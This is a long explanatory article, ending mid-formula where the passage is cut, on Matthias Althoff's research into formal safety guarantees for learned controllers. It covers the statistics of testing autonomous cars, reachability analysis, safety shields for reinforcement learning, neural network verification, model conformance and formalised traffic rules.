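# Matthias Althoff on what formal guarantees can and cannot give learning systems

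## What does Matthias Althoff mean by a formal guarantee?

Matthias Althoff is professor of cyber-physical systems at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). These are systems whose computations are closely tied to their physical behaviour, such as the autonomous vehicles, smart grids, intelligent production systems and medical robots listed in his Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) profile, *Research Group Matthias Althoff*. He works on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement, and much of his recent research concerns systems in which a learned component chooses the actions. He and his co-authors use "formal guarantee" to mean a proof that such a system stays within a set of states defined as safe under all conditions within stated limits. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the system, so its reliability for the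 real system depends on how well the model and the limits match reality.

Althoff took a diploma in mechanical engineering and a doctorate in electrical engineering at TUM, then worked at Carnegie Mellon University and the Technische Universität Ilmenau before returning to Munich as a professor in computer science. His main tool is reachability analysis, which calculates every state that a system could enter. He built CORA, an open-source toolbox for these calculations. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) used it for the experiments in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that Althoff co-wrote. The German Research Foundation (DFG), in *Professor Dr.-Ing. Matthias Althoff*, lists grants for safeguarding AI in power systems, formalising traffic rules and generating test cases for autonomous vehicles. Althoff does not reject testing, as the last of these topics shows.

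### Why testing alone is not enough

"Testing alone is not enough to validate an autonomous car," Althoff told TUM's research magazine, Faszination Forschung, in *Looking into the Future* (2022). He said a car would have to cover around 440 million kilometres to establish with 95% confidence that it drives as reliably as a human, which he considered inefficient. He also argued that a car will never experience the vast majority of possible situations, because the sharpness of a bend, the width of a lane, and the number and speed of other vehicles can combine in so many ways.

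The magazine gives no source for the 440 million, but the figure probably goes back to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. There Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, arrived at 275 million miles, or about 443 million kilometres, for the same level of confidence. Their reasoning is short. Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile, and R = 1 − F the chance of completing that mile without one. A car with reliability R then completes n miles without failure with probability Rⁿ. If that probability is only 5%, a clean record over n miles is good evidence that the car's true failure rate is no higher than F. Writing C for the confidence, so that C = 1 − Rⁿ, and solving for n gives

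n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For C = 0.95 the numerator is about −3, and for a very small F the denominator is very close to −F, so the distance needed is about 3 / F. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a distance of about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

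The figure of 275 million miles applies to deaths and assumes that none occur. For reported injuries, which are about seventy times as common, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without one would be enough. They also calculated that it would take 11 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below the human one, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised estimates in the billions for using the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This criticism doesn't apply to the 275 million miles, which were calculated with the binomial distribution.

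In a more basic complaint on a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pointed out that nobody develops a vehicle without taking precautions first, and proposed asking how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. On that view, engineers don't have to choose between driving miles and proving safety, since a proof is one way to gain some confidence before the first mile.

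Since Althoff made his remark, the robotaxi operator Waymo has driven roughly the distance he named. It reports 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver through June 2026. At its stated pace of over 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in early July. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death.

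Independent research also found a reduction in crashes, though a smaller one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, the rate was 68% below that of human drivers. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the comparison is limited because the cars did not use freeways during the study period and often drove empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Empty seats cannot explain the whole reduction, because Waymo finds a similar reduction, of 82%, in crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle.

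Driving has produced the statistical evidence of safety that Althoff doubted it could produce efficiently, but only for injuries and not yet for deaths. The 3 / F rule applies only when there have been no deaths, and Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, was thrown into the path of another car and died. The Waymo may well have been blameless, but the human death rate in the calculation also includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the same method requires about 4.7 / F, or some 435 million miles. Waymo says that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities. Its total also combines miles driven by many versions of the software, whereas the formula assumes that the car doesn't change. And the company gathered these miles largely by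 carrying paying passengers, while Kalra and Paddock wanted to know whether test-driving could show that the cars were safe before release.

Althoff's point about variety has held up better. A crash rate averages over the situations a fleet has met, weighted roughly by how often it met them. Waymo had driven hundreds of millions of miles by November 2026, when it had to stop driving on California's freeways after what it called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). A proof could have helped only if its model of the road had allowed for construction zones.

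### Checking infinitely many futures

To cover situations that no test car has met, Althoff reasons about sets of situations instead of single ones.

A *policy* is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action in each state. For a car, the state might be the position, speed and heading of the car and the vehicles around it, and an action might be a steering angle and an acceleration. Engineers often train a policy by *reinforcement learning*, in which it learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

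A *specification* is a formal statement of what counts as safe. It may be a set of permitted states, such as all those in which the car touches nothing, or a traffic rule written in logic. Specifications are hard to get right. One that treats every stop as safe, for example, would permit dangerous stops. Understanding AI found that most of the mistakes Waymo's cars made were due to excessive caution, often stopping in the wrong place. One car stopped in a freeway lane just past an entrance ramp. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell onto the road below.

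The *reachable set* contains all states that the system could enter from its current state, given every permitted disturbance and every permitted behaviour of others. Suppose the car in front is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared and accelerate at no more than 2. One second from now, it will be between 16 and 21 metres further on. If the automated car's own possible positions do not overlap with that stretch, the two cars cannot be touching at that moment, and nobody has to test the infinitely many positions one by one. A full check also covers every moment within that second and every other road user.

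Real vehicles have more complicated dynamics, and a computer usually cannot calculate their exact reachable sets within milliseconds. Althoff therefore works with simple models and computes an *over-approximation*, a set that contains the true reachable set and perhaps more. In the example, one could round the stretch outward to 15 to 22 metres. If the larger stretch is collision-free, the smaller one is too. An overlap with the larger stretch may be a false alarm, so the approximation can only make the check more cautious.

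The software that Faszination Forschung described in 2022 looked three to six seconds ahead in this way, and allowed a route only if no collision was foreseeable and an emergency manoeuvre remained available. Althoff's research car, EDGAR, likewise generates several possible motion plans and executes only those it can prove safe, according to MCML's *Autonomous Driving* (2025).

### Three grades of safety

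Much of the research called safe reinforcement learning offers no proof of safety. Krasowski and colleagues sort the field by how strong its safety guarantees are.

The weakest grade uses *soft constraints*, which put safety into the training objective, for example as a penalty in the reward or as a constraint that the policy should satisfy while it maximises the reward. The policy can still try anything, so it may behave dangerously during training, especially early on. It usually becomes safer with practice, but nothing guarantees that the trained policy is safe. It may exploit a detail that the designer left out of the reward. Even with a correct reward, it may fail in states unlike those it was trained on, or learn to act safely while ignoring its task. The great advantage of soft constraints is that they need no explicit model of the system, because the policy learns about safety from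 experience. The survey recommends them for non-critical settings, where an unsafe action does no major damage.

With *probabilistic guarantees*, a model estimates how likely an action is to be safe, and the method restricts the policy accordingly. The method will still occasionally allow an unsafe action. Krasowski and colleagues consider these guarantees especially suitable where engineers cannot put firm bounds on measurement errors, modelling errors and disturbances. For example, if wind gusts have no maximum strength, engineers can say that a very strong gust is unlikely, but they cannot set a limit that no gust will exceed.

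*Hard guarantees* rule out every violation of the specification, during both training and operation, as long as the model's assumptions hold. The survey calls this provably safe reinforcement learning, and it is the level of guarantee Althoff means when he uses the term. Hard guarantees require prior knowledge of the system in the form of a conformant model, one whose possible behaviours include all safety-relevant behaviours of the real system. According to the survey, the approach is not applicable where no such model exists. The survey reserves hard guarantees for applications where failure would be disastrous, such as autonomous driving, human-robot collaboration and energy grids.

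Few papers meet this standard. The survey classifies 47 of the 620 papers from its literature search as provably safe, and some of those qualify only under the added assumption that disturbances are bounded. The count excludes methods that verify a policy only after it has been learned, because they offer no protection during learning.

### The safety function

The survey expresses the hard guarantee through a single test, the *safety function* φ (the Greek letter phi). For a state s and an action a,

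φ(s, a) = 1 if the pair (s, a) is verified safe, and 0 otherwise.

The verifier over-approximates the set of states that could follow from taking action a in state s. It then checks that every state in this set satisfies the specification and leaves at least one action that keeps the system safe until the end of the episode, meaning the period of operation under consideration. Without the second condition, a car that hasn't hit anything yet could pass the test while heading for a wall too fast to stop in time.

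Let A be the set of all actions, Aₛ(s) the actions that are truly safe in state s, and Aᵩ(s) the actions for which φ returns 1. Then

Aᵩ(s) ⊆ Aₛ(s) ⊆ A,

so every verified action is safe, but not every safe action is verified. The first part follows from the over-approximation. If the enlarged set of future states passes the check, then so does the true set inside it. The reverse fails, because the enlarged set may stick out into unsafe territory where the true set does not. The function φ may therefore reject a safe action, and it must never accept an unsafe one. A wrong rejection costs some performance, perhaps an overtaking manoeuvre that the car could have completed. A single wrong acceptance would destroy the guarantee.

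A state is provably safe if it satisfies the specification and φ accepts at least one action in that state. According to the survey's Proposition 1, a system that starts in a provably safe state has a sequence of provably safe actions that keeps it within the specification until the end of the episode.

The proof is by induction. The first state is provably safe by assumption, so it has a verified action. φ accepts an action only if every state that could follow is safe and has a verified action of its own. So when the system takes a verified action from a provably safe state, the state it enters is also provably safe, and the same argument applies there. Only the last state of a finite episode needs no further action.

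The proof can be this brief because the definition of φ already contains most of what must be proved. The definition also appears circular, since accepting an action now requires establishing that φ will accept another one later. Krasowski and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this circularity. One is to predict a whole sequence of actions and require that it end in a region known to be safe. The other is to compute a *control invariant set* in advance, a set of safe states in which a suitable controller can keep the system indefinitely despite bounded disturbances. At runtime it is then enough to check that the next states all lie inside this set.

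For their simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, they took the second way, and the check shows how a computer can deal with infinitely many states at once. The invariant set has flat faces, so that a state s belongs to it if Hs ≤ q, with one row of the matrix H for each face. The reachable set is a *zonotope*, a symmetric shape with a centre c and a matrix G whose columns say how far it stretches in various directions. The whole shape lies inside the invariant set exactly when

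Hc + |HG|**1** ≤ q,

where the bars mean that every entry is made positive and **1** is a column of ones. The term Hc locates the centre with respect to each face, and |HG|**1** is the furthest that the shape extends towards that face. One comparison per face settles the matter for every state in the set.

Proposition 1 guarantees that a safe action exists, not that the policy will choose it, so something else must prevent the policy from choosing an unsafe one. The guarantee also applies only if the system starts in a state where φ accepts at least one action. A verifier that rejected every action would never accept an unsafe one, but no starting state would be provably safe, so the proposition would be true but useless. The practical value of a guarantee therefore depends on how much of Aₛ(s) the verifier can identify in the time available.

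## Why put a safety shield around a learned policy instead of verifying the policy?

A *safety shield* is a runtime check that lets only verified actions reach the system, whatever the policy proposes. The alternative is to verify the policy itself by proving that the actions its neural network chooses will keep the system within the specification. Either approach can provide a guarantee, and Althoff's group works on both. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant, Althoff and colleagues (2025) write that policies in safety-critical settings "have to be verified or safeguarded".

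Verifying only the finished policy offers no protection during learning. Krasowski and colleagues consider that protection essential when engineers train or fine-tune a policy on safety-critical tasks in the physical world. A robot arm, for example, could hit someone during training, before the policy has been verified. The argument is weaker if all the training happens in simulation and nobody changes the policy afterwards.

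They also state that a shield can use a model much simpler than the full environment, provided the model is conformant. The model in a car's shield must include how hard the car in front can brake, but not what would make its driver brake that hard.

Pek and Althoff give a third reason in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. Their shield works with any motion planner, which they consider especially important when engineers change the planner or use machine learning in it.

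The way shields work suggests two further reasons. First, the proof that a shielded system stays safe uses only the properties of verified actions, so it requires no proof about the network, whatever the network's size. Second, a shield can use a simpler model of the world. A model for verifying a policy can also be simplified, but it must supply everything the network takes as input. For a policy that steers by camera, it would have to describe the images that each situation could produce. A shield can work from the positions and dimensions of objects, although something must still measure these correctly.

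### Three ways to change an unsafe action

Suppose two cars are driving at 20 m/s, one 30 metres behind the other. The leader can brake at up to 8 m/s² and the follower at up to 6 m/s². Once a second, the follower's policy chooses an acceleration between −6 and 2 m/s². The shield accepts the choice if the follower could hold that acceleration for one second and then stop behind the leader, even if the leader brakes as hard as possible from the start of that second.

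If the follower holds its speed for a second and then brakes, it travels

20 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 53.3 metres.

The leader stops after 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres. The follower is never slower than the leader, so the gap is smallest when both cars have stopped. The required gap is 28.3 metres and the cars have 30, so the safety function φ returns 1.

If the follower instead accelerates at 2 m/s², it travels 21 metres in the first second and reaches 22 metres per second. It then needs another 22² / (2 × 6) = 40.3 metres to stop. The required gap is now 36.3 metres, so φ returns 0. The highest acceleration that passes the check is about 0.43 m/s².

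Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways of dealing with the rejected action.

*Action replacement* checks the action after the policy has chosen it. The system carries out the action if φ accepts it and otherwise substitutes a verified one, which may be a random draw from the verified actions or the output of a fail-safe controller. In the example, a random draw could give any acceleration from −6 to 0.43 m/s², while a fail-safe controller might brake at 6 m/s². Replacement needs only one verified action. When there is no time to work out the whole set of verified actions, a fail-safe controller is the only feasible option, according to the survey.

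*Action projection* also waits for the policy, but then looks for the verified action closest to the proposed one. It solves the problem

minimise dist(a, a′) subject to φ(s, a′) = 1,

where a is the proposed action and a′ the one the system will carry out. The follower would accelerate at 0.43 m/s². This respects the policy's wishes as far as possible, but leaves no margin: if the leader does brake fully, the follower must brake fully too. Krasowski and colleagues found that a few unsafe proposals in a row could leave very few verified actions. Small numerical errors also made the problem unsolvable at times, so that they needed a backup anyway.

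*Action masking* removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, which is simple when the list of actions is short. Suppose the policy would brake with probability 20%, hold its speed with 30% and accelerate with 50%. If accelerating is unsafe, the mask sets its probability to zero and divides the other two by their sum, which gives 40% for braking and 60% for holding speed.

Masking is harder when the actions form a continuous range. The survey proposed a method for this case, which it describes as the first, that shrinks the full range of actions onto the verified range. The two ranges must have the same centre. In the example the full range is centred on −2 m/s², so the method could use only accelerations from −4.43 to 0.43 m/s². The follower could no longer brake at full strength, and a harmless proposal to hold its speed would become gentle braking at about 0.8 m/s².

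### The fail-safe manoeuvre

The follower in the example is safe because it always has a braking plan in reserve. In Althoff's work on driving, such a plan is a *fail-safe manoeuvre*, a verified backup that brings the system to a safe state if no new plan can be verified.

Pek and Althoff build the safety shield into every planning cycle. An ordinary planner, which may be a learned one, proposes an intended motion that avoids collisions if other road users do what they will most likely do. The shield then calculates all the positions that the others could legally reach. It cuts the intended motion off at the latest point from which a safe way out is still guaranteed and appends a fail-safe manoeuvre, either braking or swerving into another lane. The manoeuvre must end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, for instance at a sufficient distance behind the car in front. The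 car may drive only the combined motion.

In the two-car example, the follower could safely accelerate at 2 m/s² for 0.78 seconds if it were able to brake at any moment. The shield has to reject the action only because the follower must hold it for a full second before the next decision.

The argument for safety is again an induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. In each cycle, it either verifies a new combined motion or continues with the previous one, which already ends safely. If the danger passes, it can verify a new motion and return to normal driving. Pek and Althoff do not use machine learning to generate the fail-safe manoeuvre, because the method must be auditable and always fast enough.

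Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Markus Koschi and Althoff published tests of such a shield in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. They built a virtual test environment from data they had recorded on drives in Munich, according to TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020). In that article, Althoff said the shield prevented accidents without making the car drive worse. Scimex's *Could a new algorithm make self-driving cars accident-proof?* reports that the algorithm never suggested an unsafe route when the researchers replayed recorded city traffic.

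Pek and Althoff also carried out 127 experiments with a real BMW. For one of them, they wrote a "malicious" planner that aimed for random speeds and weaved from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 metres per second towards a foam dummy vehicle without reacting to it. The shield took over at the last safe moment and stopped the car just in front of it. In other experiments, the car swerved around a simulated vehicle that had cut in and braked, and around a foam pedestrian. The car remained safe in all 127 experiments, but the scenes were simple, and simulated or foam road users are more predictable than real ones.

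To find out how often a shield would intervene in dense traffic, Althoff and his colleagues recorded a person driving a 17-kilometre route near Munich four times, then applied the shield to the data. On the drive with the most interventions, the shield could not verify 101 of 6,157 situations (1.64%) and would have intervened in each. About half of these interventions were justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car in front. Most of the unjustified ones occurred because the software did not include the right-of-way rules. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

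### What a shield does to learning

A shield could keep a policy safe and still prevent it from learning anything useful. Krasowski and colleagues therefore compared the three methods on two simulated tasks. One was balancing an inverted pendulum, which has two state variables, and the other was stabilising the quadrotor, which moves in a vertical plane and has six. They trained policies with five reinforcement learning algorithms and ran each configuration with ten random seeds.

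No shielded policy violated the specification. The unshielded policies violated it during training and kept doing so after their performance had levelled off. The first result mainly confirms that the software implemented the mathematics correctly, because the random disturbances came from the same bounded set that the shield assumed.

On the quadrotor, replacement with randomly drawn actions earned more reward on average than projection or masking. Shielded policies did better than unshielded ones early in training and learned about as fast or faster. Replacement and projection improved when the learner lost some reward each time the shield intervened, and with this penalty they outperformed the average unshielded policy. Krasowski and colleagues caution that results from two stabilisation tasks cannot show which method is best in general.

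Markgraf and colleagues later explained why projection benefits from a penalty. In the two-car example, proposals to accelerate at 1 and at 2 m/s² both become 0.43. They therefore earn the same reward, and the learner cannot tell that the first was closer to being safe. Markgraf and colleagues named this effect *action aliasing*. A common remedy is to subtract

w × (a − a′)²

from the reward, where w sets the strength of the penalty. The two proposals then cost about 0.32w and 2.46w, and the learner can see which way to go.

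They also asked whether the learning algorithm should treat the shield as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. If the shield is the last layer, the algorithm calculates how a small change in the proposed action would change the projected one. The projected action stays the same when the proposed action moves along the direction of projection, so the learning signal vanishes in that direction. Training often failed to converge on the harder of their four tasks when the policy always chose the same action in a given state. Adding a suitable penalty solved the problem, and treating the shield as the last layer then matched or beat treating it as part of the environment.

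Penalties don't always help. In a navigation task where the best route passes close to obstacles, they slightly worsened the results of one of the two algorithms. A policy that loses reward for approaching the limit may learn to stay too far from it.

### Shields on robot arms

Althoff's group has also tested shields on a real robot working next to people. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) present SARA shield in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*. The shield adds a braking manoeuvre to the end of each short piece of intended motion, much as Pek and Althoff do for cars. If the combined motion fails the check, the robot follows the last verified braking manoeuvre.

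An earlier version stopped the arm before a person could touch it. SARA shield permits contact as long as the arm's kinetic energy is below the injury threshold for the body part it might hit. It also checks whether the arm could trap someone against a table or another part of the robot, because a trapped hand can withstand much less than one that can move away.

With this change to the specification, the real robot arm completed 93.7% of the motion that it would have completed without a shield, compared with 55.9% for the version that avoids all contact. The robot followed a fixed pick-and-place motion, so these figures don't show how much performance a learned policy would lose. In separate collision tests with a force-measuring device, Thumm and colleagues varied the shape of the tool and the simulated body part, and no measurement exceeded its limit.

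However, the shield can accept learned policies. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for training robots to work with people, uses the shield to turn each learned action into a trajectory. The software repeats the safety check while the robot acts, because a single check beforehand would be very restrictive. The follower that decides only once a second has the same problem.

Stopping is a poor fallback for an arm that has to reach into clutter. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a form of masking that needs neither a stopping controller nor a simplified model of the robot. The group is at Berkeley, though Krasowski was a lead author of the survey with Althoff. The method samples possible positions of the arm within a region, tests them for collisions in a simulator and cuts away parts of the region until a statistical test passes. It then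 shortens any movement that would leave the remaining region, without changing the movement's direction.

Beaudin and colleagues report that their shield lost less than half as much performance as state-of-the-art safeguarding, across two robots and three policies. Some of the policies worked from images, while the shield used only a description of the objects in the scene. In exchange, they gave up the hard guarantee. With their settings, an accepted region has up to a 0.5% chance of having more than 2% of it in collision.

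### Verifying the network itself

Direct verification takes two forms, which Kochdumper, Schilling, Althoff and colleagues (2022) describe in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*. *Open-loop* verification examines the network alone and can prove, for example, that an image classifier gives the same answer despite a certain amount of noise. *Closed-loop* verification treats the network as the controller of a moving system and computes the reachable set of the two together.

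The hardest step in both is enclosing all the outputs that a network could produce from a set of inputs. Many networks are built from units that compute max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If the input set allows both signs for n of these units, there may be up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider, or about a quadrillion for 50 units. Verifiers avoid listing the combinations by over-approximating the set of outputs, but a loose over-approximation causes false alarms.

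A single unit shows how much the shape of the enclosure matters. Let x lie between −1 and 1. A zonotope has straight edges, and the best it can do is to place max(0, x) between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2, a band of height 1/2. If the enclosure may curve, one can use

x/2 + x²/2 ≤ max(0, x) ≤ x/2 + x²/2 + 1/8,

which reduces the height to a quarter of that. Kochdumper and colleagues use *polynomial zonotopes*, which can curve in this way and need not be convex. The gain matters because the errors build up from layer to layer. In closed-loop verification they also build up over time, since the enclosure at one step is the starting set for the next.

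Engineers can also train the network to be easier to verify. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) uses sets during training rather than only during verification. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies the idea to networks that represent barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function that separates a system's starting states from the unsafe ones by a boundary the system can never cross. The network serves as evidence of safety, but a verifier has to confirm that the boundary holds.

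A verified policy has advantages over a shielded one, although this comparison is inferred from how the two methods work. Once the proof is complete, the policy needs no checks at runtime and nothing overrides it. Closed-loop verification can also prove that the system reaches its goal, whereas a basic shield guarantees only that the system stays safe. These advantages matter most for a small network that controls a system with few state variables, learns in simulation and then stays fixed. If engineers retrain the network, they need a new proof, while a shield can stay as it is.

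Open-loop verification is also useful where a shield of this kind cannot be used. An image classifier, for example, does not choose actions that could be replaced with a braking manoeuvre, so a proof about its behaviour has to be about the network itself.

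## What does a guarantee depend on, and where does it stop?

Engineers who verify a network or put a shield around it prove something about a model of the real system. The phrase "up to 100 % safe" in Faszination Forschung's 2022 article is the magazine's wording, and Althoff's own papers are more careful. Althoff (2023), in *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023*, writes that verification results should carry over to "all previous observations" of the real system, which does not guarantee that they will hold for future observations.

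For a hard guarantee, Krasowski and colleagues require a conformant model, disturbances that stay within known bounds, and observations of the system's state that are correct within known noise bounds. Engineers therefore have to verify the perception software as well, which is harder than it sounds. A noise bound covers a half-metre error in a pedestrian's measured position, but it doesn't cover a pedestrian the camera software misses altogether, because the shield then calculates no reachable set for her.

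### Breaking the assumptions one at a time

In the two-car example, both cars drive at 20 m/s, and the follower may hold its speed for a second because it needs a gap of 28.3 metres and has 30. This assumes that the leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s², that the follower can brake at 6 m/s², and that the gap really is 30 metres.

Suppose the leader has better brakes than the model allows for and slows at 10 m/s². It stops after 20² / (2 × 10) = 20 metres instead of 25. The follower still travels 53.3 metres, so it needs a gap of 33.3 metres. Although its action was verified and it brakes as planned, the follower hits the leader at 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h.

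If the leader keeps to its limit but a wet road allows the follower only 4 m/s², the required gap is

20 + 20² / (2 × 4) − 25 = 45 metres,

and the follower hits the leader at about 11 m/s. If only the distance sensor is wrong and the true gap is 28 metres, the follower is about 30 centimetres short and touches the leader at 2 m/s. The arithmetic behind the proof is correct in all three crashes.

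Engineers can restore the proof by widening the assumption that failed, but the shield then permits fewer actions.

| What the shield allows for | Gap needed to hold speed | Highest acceleration it accepts at a measured 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 28.3 m | 0.43 m/s² |
| Gap up to 2 m smaller than measured | 30.3 m | −0.09 m/s² |
| Leader braking at up to 10 m/s² | 33.3 m | −0.89 m/s² |
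| Follower able to brake at only 4 m/s² | 45 m | −2.92 m/s² |
| All three | 52 m | no action passes |

In the last row, even a follower that braked at once would need 50 metres to stop and would be guaranteed only 48, so the state is not provably safe. The follower should have kept a larger distance from the start. On a busy road, other drivers would soon move into a gap of 52 metres.

### What recordings can show about a model

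Whether 8 m/s² is enough is a question of *conformance*, a formal relation between a model and the system it stands for. *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) surveys several kinds. Althoff's group mostly uses *reachset conformance*, which holds if the model's reachable set contains the real system's reachable set at every time step, for every possible test case (a starting state and a sequence of inputs). According to Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, this condition is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the system.

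Nobody can compute the reachable set of a real car, so engineers use measurements instead. They record a run, give the model the same starting state and inputs, calculate its reachable set for each time step and check that every measurement lies inside. If one lies outside, they can widen the range of disturbances the model allows until the set contains it. An optimisation program keeps the sets as small as possible, because larger ones make the shield more cautious.

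This check covers only the recorded runs. Lützow and Althoff say that one can check conformance for given samples but cannot prove it in general. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff ran into this problem when they designed controllers for a six-joint robot arm (*Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, 2021). If the model was too simple, their software often chose a controller that would have made the real arm unstable. One reason was that the tests had not provoked the behaviour that mattered, and provoking it on purpose could have endangered the robot and its operator.

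Their remedy is to repeat the process. They fit a model, design a controller, run the robot with it and check whether the new data conform to the model. If not, they add the new data to the old and start again. They also found that a more detailed model needs less added uncertainty. On the first joint, their measure of the reachable set's size was 0.0322 for a model of the arm's motion alone. It fell to 0.0022 once the model included the software that estimates velocity and the signal delay.

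Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, state that exact conformance "cannot be certified from finite data". They then calculate what finite data can provide. The simplest case has one unknown, such as the hardest braking of the car in front. Suppose engineers record n braking manoeuvres and use the hardest as their limit. If the next one comes from the same distribution, each of the n + 1 manoeuvres is equally likely to be the hardest, so the chance that the new one breaks the limit is 1 / (n + 1). For a model with d adjustable limits, the average chance that a new run falls outside is at most

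d / (n + 1).

Their pendulum model has five such limits, so with 500 recorded runs the average chance of a miss is at most 1%. With confidence above 99.9999%, at least 95% of new runs will conform. Raising the 95% to 98% at the same confidence would take about 1,160 runs. In simulations where the "real" pendulum was 5% longer than the modelled one, 5 of 2,400 trials (about 0.2%) fell below the bound, within the 1% allowed.

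These figures are useful for a model, but they don't amount to a hard guarantee. Each run in the experiments lasted half a second, and the formula requires about five million runs to bring the average chance of a miss down to one in a million. Testing models therefore involves a milder form of the difficulty that Althoff sees in testing cars. It is milder because engineers need to record how hard cars brake, not every traffic situation in which they might brake. The formula also requires the recordings to come from the same conditions as later use, so data from dry roads give no assurance about ice.

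### From traffic law to logic

A conformant model is of little use if the specification is wrong. No car can meet the specification that it never collides with anything, because another driver can hit it even when it is parked. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers often weaken the specification to *legal safety*, the guarantee that the system does not cause an accident. A fleet of legally safe cars would still be in accidents that others make inevitable.

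Legal safety also means that Pek and Althoff's shield accounts only for legal behaviour by other road users. If it had to allow for everything an oncoming car can physically do, including a sudden swerve across the centre line, it could hardly permit driving on a two-way road. The proof therefore depends on other road users obeying the rules that the model includes.

A computer cannot check a rule until someone has put it into precise terms. German traffic law, for example, requires drivers as a rule to keep far enough back to stop even if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. Engineers can express such rules in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. With G for "always", the rule might become

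G(following → gap ≥ d), where d = vt + v² / 2b − u² / 2B.

Here v and u are the speeds of the follower and the leader, b and B are their maximum braking rates, and t is the time before the follower brakes. With the numbers from the two-car example, d is again 28.3 metres. The law does not specify these numbers or list the exceptions that "as a rule" allows for. The formula is an interpretation of the law, and a court might prefer another.

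Some rules are harder to enforce than others. The survey gives the example of waiting at a red light and moving off safely but quickly when it turns green. Waiting at the light is a safety property, meaning that any violation shows up in a finite recording, in this case when the car crosses the line. If the rule only requires the car to move off eventually, no finite recording can prove a violation, because the car might still move later. Engineers have to add a deadline and decide what should happen if a pedestrian is still crossing when it expires.

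Rules about sequences also require a stricter match between the model and the real system. Suppose a model pendulum can swing left and stay there, or swing right and stay there, while the real one can change sides. Every measured position lies in the model's reachable set, so the model passes the reachset test. But a proof that the pendulum never changes sides would hold for the model and not for the real pendulum. Transferring such a proof requires *trace conformance*, which means the model can reproduce every whole sequence of the real system's outputs. Lützow and colleagues can also identify trace-conformant models, though these generally need more uncertainty and are therefore more conservative.

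The survey found a "low variety of safety specifications" in the research it reviewed, mainly stabilisation and reach-avoid tasks. Stabilisation means keeping a system close to a desired state, and in a reach-avoid task the system must reach a goal without entering forbidden states.

A later dissertation that Althoff supervised, Krasowski's *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), goes further, including work on formalising marine traffic rules in temporal logic and on provable compliance with traffic rules on the open sea. In numerical evaluations across the dissertation, combining verification with learning kept policies within their specifications during both training and deployment. These policies typically learned about as fast as, or faster than, policies trained with the rules reflected only in the reward. Ships on the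 open sea have more room and less traffic around them than cars in a city, so the result does not show that the method would work for urban traffic law.

### The cost of computing reachable sets

Even with a good model and a clear specification, the computer has to finish the check before the system must act. The amount of computation grows with the number of state variables, at a rate that depends on the method.

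*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* treats safety as a game in which the controller acts to keep the system safe and the disturbance acts against it. It can handle safe sets of almost any shape. Solving the game usually means calculating a value at every point of a grid that covers all the states. With 100 points per state variable, four variables require 100 million points and six require a trillion. Krasowski and colleagues call the method infeasible for systems with more than four state variables, although some systems have special features that make it workable.

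Set-based methods, which Althoff's group uses, follow a whole set forward in time without a grid. Suppose that the next state is As + w, where the matrix A describes the system's motion and w is the disturbance. If the current states form a zonotope with centre c and matrix G, and the disturbances form one with centre c′ and matrix G′, then the next zonotope has

centre Ac + c′ and matrix [AG G′].

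The computer multiplies by A, adds the centres and writes the two matrices side by side. For most ways of representing sets, the computation these methods need grows polynomially with the number of state variables. But these representations cannot describe every shape, and for nonlinear systems the methods have to add a margin for error.

The survey's own bottleneck came after this step. To check that the quadrotor would stay in its safe set, the software first had to describe that set by its flat faces, or *half-spaces*. A zonotope whose matrix has p columns in n dimensions can have up to

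2 × C(p, n − 1)

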